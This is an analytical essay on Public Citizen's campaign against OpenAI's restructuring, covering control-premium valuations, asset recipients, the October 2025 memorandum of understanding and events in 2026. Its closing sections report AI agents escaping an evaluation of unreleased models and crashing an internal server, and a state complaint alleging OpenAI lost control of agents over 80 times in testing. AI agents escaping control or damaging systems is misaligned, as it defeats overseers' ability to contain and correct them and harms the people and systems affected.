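Weissman treated $30 billion as the minimum. He argued that the buyer in an ordinary takeover gains the power to manage a business differently, but that OpenAI's new controllers would also gain the freedom to run it for profit. OpenAI's operating agreement had ranked profit below the mission.

The Markup (2025) noted that the exact value of such a premium was hard to determine. One difficulty is deciding what the premium should be a percentage of. Analysts normally use the price of the shares a buyer acquires, so someone buying 51% of OpenAI at that valuation would pay a premium of between $15 billion and $23 billion on $76.5 billion of shares. Weissman could reply that the charity controlled the whole business and should be paid accordingly. But the charity was giving up control without selling a matching block of shares,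 so ordinary takeovers are a poor guide to the price.

The $150 billion may also have included some of the premium already, because investors who expect a company to escape its restrictions will pay for that in advance. Public Citizen cited a report that the new investment depended on removing the profit cap. Fortune later reported that OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. If the $150 billion included a premium of 20 to 30%, the premium was worth about $25 billion to $35 billion.

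This figure is also in some tension with Weissman's main accusation, because it is not obvious why anyone would pay $30 billion to be free of a charity that had been a rubber stamp since November 2023. The best explanation is that the charity kept a legal right that a future board might use, and investors had shown that they wanted that right removed.

Weissman wanted separate compensation for removing the profit cap. In the sixth letter, Public Citizen proposed that the for-profit should pay at least the difference between OpenAI's estimated value of $500 billion and what the company would have been worth with the cap still in place. On this test, the $100 billion stake that OpenAI had announced is too little if the capped company would have been worth less than $400 billion. At a capped value of $350 billion, for example, the for-profit would owe at least $150 billion.

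Nobody can observe the capped value, and Weissman did not estimate it. He pointed out that OpenAI's valuation had risen from $86 billion to $500 billion in less than two years, and thought the rise was largely due to the change in structure. But he also credited new technology and a growing market share, and offered no way to separate the causes.

The test may not measure the charity's loss anyway. Removing the cap made it easier for OpenAI to raise capital, so part of the gap could be new value that the charity would never have received under the old arrangement. The charity gave up a small chance at enormous profits. For example, a hypothetical 2% chance of $5 trillion above the caps is worth $100 billion before discounting for the wait, and a 1% chance is worth $50 billion. Small disagreements about the future of AI therefore change the estimate of the loss by tens of billions of dollars.

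The two claims also overlap. Weissman wanted a larger control premium because the business would be free to maximize profit, and a further payment because investors could keep the profit. A buyer would see these partly as the same benefit, so adding the two amounts could mean charging the buyer twice for it.

This uncertainty is a good reason for Weissman's demand that the attorneys general set the amount without relying on financial advisers chosen by OpenAI. He made the demand in *OpenAI Restructuring Plan Must Require Payback of Assets’ Value to Independent Charity*, a statement Public Citizen issued the day OpenAI announced the separation plan. He also acknowledged that the right figure depended on details that were not public.

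### Why Weissman wanted a new recipient

By the sixth letter, Weissman cared even more about who received the assets than about the amount. He had made the full argument to both states in the fifth letter, saying that OpenAI Nonprofit could not bargain honestly with its own business because its directors owed their seats to the events of November 2023. The directors had also reportedly accepted money from investors on the condition that the charity give up control within two years, and so had given up their bargaining power before the negotiations began.

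Altman was on both sides of the negotiation, as a director of the charity and the expected chief executive of the independent company. Weissman thought recusal would not help, because the other directors were too close to Altman. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was considering giving Altman a 7% stake, worth roughly $10 billion. Altman reportedly denied this to staff, but Taylor confirmed that the board had discussed whether giving him equity would benefit "the company and our mission." Weissman objected to that phrase, arguing that the charity's directors should not consider the company's interests when negotiating with it.

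Weissman argued that a $30 billion payment would almost certainly come in shares, because OpenAI needed its cash for computing power. That stake would be 20% of a $150 billion company and would probably make OpenAI Nonprofit the largest shareholder, which would put it back in a position to direct the business after failing to do so before. He expected the new investors to resist this by limiting the charity's votes or restricting when it could sell its shares, and he did not trust the existing board to negotiate those terms.

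An independent charity would solve the problems with Altman and the board, but not those that come from holding OpenAI shares. Its wealth would rise and fall with OpenAI's, at least until it could sell. A foundation for AI safety might then hesitate to fund research that threatened the company's profits. Investors would also have the same reasons to restrict its votes. In the Blue Cross case, the California HealthCare Foundation, one of the two independent recipients, put its WellPoint shares into a voting trust, according to Law Insider's *Amended and Restated Voting Trust Agreement* (1997). Documents that the law firm Reed & Davidson sent to the Federal Election Commission (1999) show that WellPoint's charter limited how much of the company any one holder could own, with an exemption tied to such a trust.

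The mission would also be harder to carry out, because an independent charity with a minority of the shares could fund good work but could not order OpenAI to delay a dangerous product. In the sixth letter, Weissman avoided this problem by asking the states to transfer the controlling interest to new charities, whose directors would at least be independent of Altman. But he did not explain how several charities would share control of one company, or what they would do if the staff threatened to leave again.

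### Accountability to shareholders

The sixth letter also objected to the plan's corporate governance, warning that the business would answer to almost nobody. Weissman compared OpenAI's plan to a dual-class share structure, in which shares with extra votes let a small group control a company. This "double level of unaccountability" would protect the business from the outside shareholders who can discipline managers at a publicly traded firm.

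This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. Shareholders usually discipline managers for earning too little, and the 2019 structure was meant to stop that pressure from overriding the mission. Weissman objected in September 2025 that investors would be too weak, but in January 2024 he had objected that they were powerful enough to reverse the board's decision to dismiss Altman.

The two positions are compatible if the charity is a rubber stamp. Protecting managers from shareholders is an advantage when a charity supervises them in the shareholders' place, but without that supervision the managers answer to nobody. Outside shareholders might also object to deals that enrich a chief executive at the company's expense, which would address some of Weissman's worries about Altman. But the complaint depends on his earlier claim that the charity had lost control, and adds no evidence for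 it.

### The proposal for AGI

Money could not replace everything the charity would lose in a separation, because its mission concerned who would control AGI. The expert board proposed in the fourth letter was meant to make up for what money could not. Twice a year, OpenAI would give the board a full report on its technology, focusing on projects that moved toward AGI. The board could protect legitimate trade secrets, but it would publish brief reports on OpenAI's progress and send the attorney general more detailed ones.

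If the board found that OpenAI had built AGI, California would either take over the technology, managing and licensing it for humanity's benefit, or at least receive a free license with the right to license others, as the federal government would.

The board would also take the decision about AGI away from OpenAI's directors, whose commercial incentives had worried Weissman in his second letter. He admitted that experts had no agreed definition of AGI and disagreed widely about how close it was, and that no regulatory structure existed to ensure its safe and beneficial use. But he argued that the conversion would force California to deal with these questions anyway.

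He did not discuss how a transfer to California would affect the concentration of power, which OpenAI's charter also warns against. A state that owned the only AGI would itself have a monopoly. The licensing option reduces that danger by involving a second government and other users, but somebody must judge whether a user's safety guarantees are good enough.

The proposal would also have reduced the payment to charity. Much of the value of OpenAI's unlimited profits came from the chance that it would build and sell AGI. Investors would pay less for a company that had to give AGI to two governments for free, and less still for one that had to surrender it. Weissman asked for both the $30 billion and the AGI conditions without mentioning that the conditions would reduce the payment. In December 2024 he asked only that OpenAI share AGI "broadly," and the sixth letter does not mention AGI.

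## What the attorneys general decided and what followed

Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October 2024, before Weissman had written to her. The Delaware Department of Justice said she was reacting to news that OpenAI planned to convert the charity into a for-profit company.

The start of California's investigation is harder to date. According to the California Department of Justice, Bonta spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's "initial plan to restructure" and then its revised plan. That would put the start around April 2024, about five months before Reuters reported that OpenAI had decided to convert. Bonta may have been rounding, or his office may have started with a different question. If it started with the charity's conduct, Weissman's first two letters are a plausible cause.

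Lamerdin, who signed California's December inquiry, had also received Weissman's March and June letters. The inquiry covered the value of OpenAI's assets, as Weissman had urged in June. But any charity regulator would ask about that in a conversion, so the overlap is weak evidence that the letters influenced the inquiry.

Others were also lobbying the states. Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, wrote to Bonta on 12 December 2024. According to The Markup, it argued that a conversion would encourage startups to use nonprofit tax status until they began making money. The coalition of labor and nonprofit groups petitioned Bonta in April 2025, and Not For Private Gain, a group that included former OpenAI employees, published an open letter two weeks later. Fortune noted that the coalition concentrated on getting the charity fair market value. Not For Private Gain cared more about keeping the charity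 in control. The states' eventual decision was closest to Not For Private Gain's position, since Public Citizen and the coalition both wanted the assets to go to somebody else.

### OpenAI's case for a richer charity

The charity might have waited decades for profits above the caps, or never received any. Ordinary shares would give it wealth it could use much sooner. Taylor said the charity now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). He promised $25 billion for health research and for protection against AI's risks, but did not say when the charity would spend it.

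OpenAI also needed capital. Altman put the company's financial obligations over the next few years at $1.4 trillion and said a stock market listing was its most likely path.

Taylor's argument is reasonable if AGI is close and money spent beforehand can make it safer. But the charity gave up its claim to extreme profits, and that claim would have been most valuable if AGI made OpenAI extraordinarily rich. Weissman also objected to exactly this outcome, a richer charity with the same directors.

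During 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was behind their campaigns. Weissman accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics, although Public Citizen had received no subpoena. A company fighting a lawsuit can fairly ask whether its opponent is funding other critics. But a small nonprofit has to spend time and money answering a subpoena, so receiving one can discourage criticism whatever the sender intends. The fact that Public Citizen wasn't subpoenaed is a small point in OpenAI's favor, because a campaign to silence opponents of the restructuring would probably have included one of the earliest.

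### The terms of October 2025

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, with nearly the same conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the charity control of the business through Class N shares. These shares give the charity's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The company also needs the charity's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or create new shares that can vote for directors.

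This control has two gaps. First, the charity's board can choose to give up its Class N shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, which gives the state time to sue but not a veto. Second, the company's charter also lets two-thirds of shareholders remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Investors could use this power against directors they thought too devoted to the mission, though the charity's own shares would make the vote harder to win.

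The terms are stricter on safety and security issues, where the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The charity's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.

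The terms on independence are much weaker. When the deal closed, Kolter was the only director of the charity who did not also sit on the company's board. The MoU gave OpenAI a year to add a second. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, partly from the company's chief compliance officer.

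The charity received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could tempt the charity to favor speed over caution, including when its own safety committee was deciding whether to release a model.

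Both states also gained regular ways to monitor the company. California's attorney general can meet senior company staff every quarter and members of the charity's strategy committee twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

### What Public Citizen asked for and what it got

| Public Citizen's request | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|
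| Dissolve OpenAI Nonprofit | Neither state tried to |
| Pay at least $30 billion (2024), later close to $100 billion (May 2025) | The charity received shares worth about $130 billion and a warrant |
| Value the assets independently of OpenAI | Delaware hired its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company |
| Pay new, independent charities | The existing charity received the shares |
| Prevent a private monopoly over AGI | The public gained no rights over AGI |

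Weissman did best on the amount the charity received. In May 2025, Public Citizen estimated that the for-profit would have to pay close to $100 billion to become fully independent. Five months later, the charity received a stake worth $130 billion and kept formal control. Its previous stake was about 2%, according to 2023 reporting that Not For Private Gain cites. At the company's $500 billion valuation, 2% would have been worth $10 billion, so most of the new stake was payment for giving up profits above the caps.

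The $130 billion stake may still have been too little. Under the test in Weissman's sixth letter, it was enough only if OpenAI would have been worth at least $370 billion with the caps in place. The MoU gives no value for the stake, and records that Bonta relied on OpenAI's information and on its representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the charity. Moelis gave Delaware a check on OpenAI's figures, which was part of what Weissman wanted, but Jennings's announcement gave no valuation either.

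The states rejected both his main request, to replace the charity as the recipient, and his fallback, to send only the new payment to another one.

The result on AGI was worse than a simple refusal. OpenAI agreed to an independent expert panel, which Public Citizen (2024) had also proposed, but in its new contract with Microsoft and for a different purpose. The panel will verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has built AGI. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies such a declaration or through 2030, whichever comes first.

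The panel can therefore reject a premature declaration of AGI, but it doesn't address Weissman's worry that OpenAI would delay declaring it. Microsoft also keeps some commercial rights through 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI had once promised that the charity would govern AGI, and Not For Private Gain called the end of that promise "a poignant loss."

The states did not answer the main accusation behind Weissman's call for dissolution, and the MoU contains no finding on whether the charity had abandoned its purpose before October 2025. Bonta promised only not to object to the recapitalization, provided that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and he expressly reserved all his rights. The agreement does not prevent California from bringing a case against the charity later.

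### Whether the states won anything

Weissman thought they had won very little. In May, Public Citizen had asked whether the charity would be free to sell its new shares or vote them against management, and the MoU answers neither question. On 28 October, Public Citizen called the deal an attempt to "entrench the status quo." Weissman predicted that the charity would act as a corporate foundation, doing some good work while serving the company's interests. He suspected that its plan to fund "technical solutions to AI resilience" would help the business. He told reporters that the charity's control "is illusory because there is no evidence" of it ever imposing its values on the company.

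Members of the nonprofit coalition largely agreed. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said, "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. But Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, though he said its value would depend on who sat on it and how active they were.

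The best case for the deal comes from other critics of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain called the restructuring contrary to the charity's mission but still "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan. Under that plan, the charity would have been a minority shareholder that gave money to health, education and science. The states would have lost nearly all their power to supervise the business, because they oversee charities and the charity would no longer have run it. Under the final deal, the states can act if the safety committee allows a dangerous release for commercial reasons. They can also enforce specific promises, which is easier than proving that directors broke their general duty to a charity.

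Not For Private Gain and Weissman disagreed more about what to compare the terms with than about the terms themselves. The group granted that the power to appoint directors would be "effectively meaningless" if the people on both boards were loyal mainly to the company. It also regretted that the mission took priority only on safety and security, which left OpenAI free to weigh profit in other decisions, such as those about lobbying. Weissman's case depended on his view that the people given the new powers would not use them, which could be tested over the next year.

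### The charity's control in 2026

Kolter gave the best evidence against Weissman's claim that there was "no evidence whatsoever" of control when he testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. Its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and nobody had resisted, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). This is stronger evidence of control than the May 2025 decision to keep the charity in charge, because the committee's requests, as far as Kolter described them, involved no attorney general. But the public does not know when the delays happened, how long they lasted or what they cost the company. The committee might be able to postpone a release briefly but still be unable to cancel a profitable one.

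Taylor's testimony was more helpful to Weissman. When a lawyer asked whether the charity had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor said the company "does AI research and ensures safety," and called the charity a "grantmaking organization." The charity isn't supposed to do the research itself, but under the MoU it is supposed to supervise the company's safety decisions. The charity Taylor described is close to the corporate foundation Weissman had predicted.

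The charity made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the deal, to run its grant programs. By early September it still had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. All members of the safety committee were part-time directors. The charity planned to spend at least $1 billion in its first year of grantmaking, less than 1% of its stake in the company, then worth close to $200 billion. In June it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appeared to be paying for their partnerships with company funds, so if OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid too, the charity was covering a corporate expense.

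Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reported that the jury had rejected Musk's $150 billion suit. The claims failed because Musk had brought them too late, so the verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. OpenAI therefore cannot fairly cite the verdict as a ruling that the charity had kept to its purpose.

OpenAI appointed Christiano to the charity's board alone on 9 September, about six weeks before the MoU's deadline for adding a second independent director. He became the second of the charity's 11 directors who did not also serve the company, and he is the kind of director Weissman had said was missing. The *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the bare minimum and suspected a public relations motive, since it came soon after the Hugging Face attack. His motives and OpenAI's matter less than the fact that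 nine directors still owe duties to both organizations.

Several of those nine also have business with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties do not prove that any director has put the company first, but they show how large a concession it was for the MoU to let the company's board judge its own members' independence.

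The Hugging Face attack that July was the hardest test of the safety terms so far. Hundreds of agents had escaped from an evaluation of unreleased models. Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required." On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

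These were decisions about safety in developing models, which the October terms placed under the charity's oversight. OpenAI said the safety committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, but has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. The MoU may have left a gap, because it entitles Kolter to the information the company gives its own board, and if managers tell that board nothing, he may hear nothing either. The charity can ask for more, but only if it knows what to ask about. Toner had described much the same problem under the old structure.

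Public Citizen joined a separate lawsuit against five AI developers on 12 November. Four days later, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability," a criticism much like the one Weissman had been making to Bonta since 2024.

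The two legal arguments differ, however. Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which requires him to prove that the charity lost control of the business. The complaint's introduction refers to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI" and does not specify which of them made the decisions. The complaint's title lists an end to the danger, an injunction and civil penalties as remedies, but not dissolution. Any penalty that the Foundation had to pay would come out of charitable funds.

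The complaint also raises doubts about the supervision that the states won in 2025. In the MoU, OpenAI promised to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations at regular meetings. The office alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If the allegations are true, the meetings did not give California enough information to judge whether the company was safe or whether the charity was supervising it.
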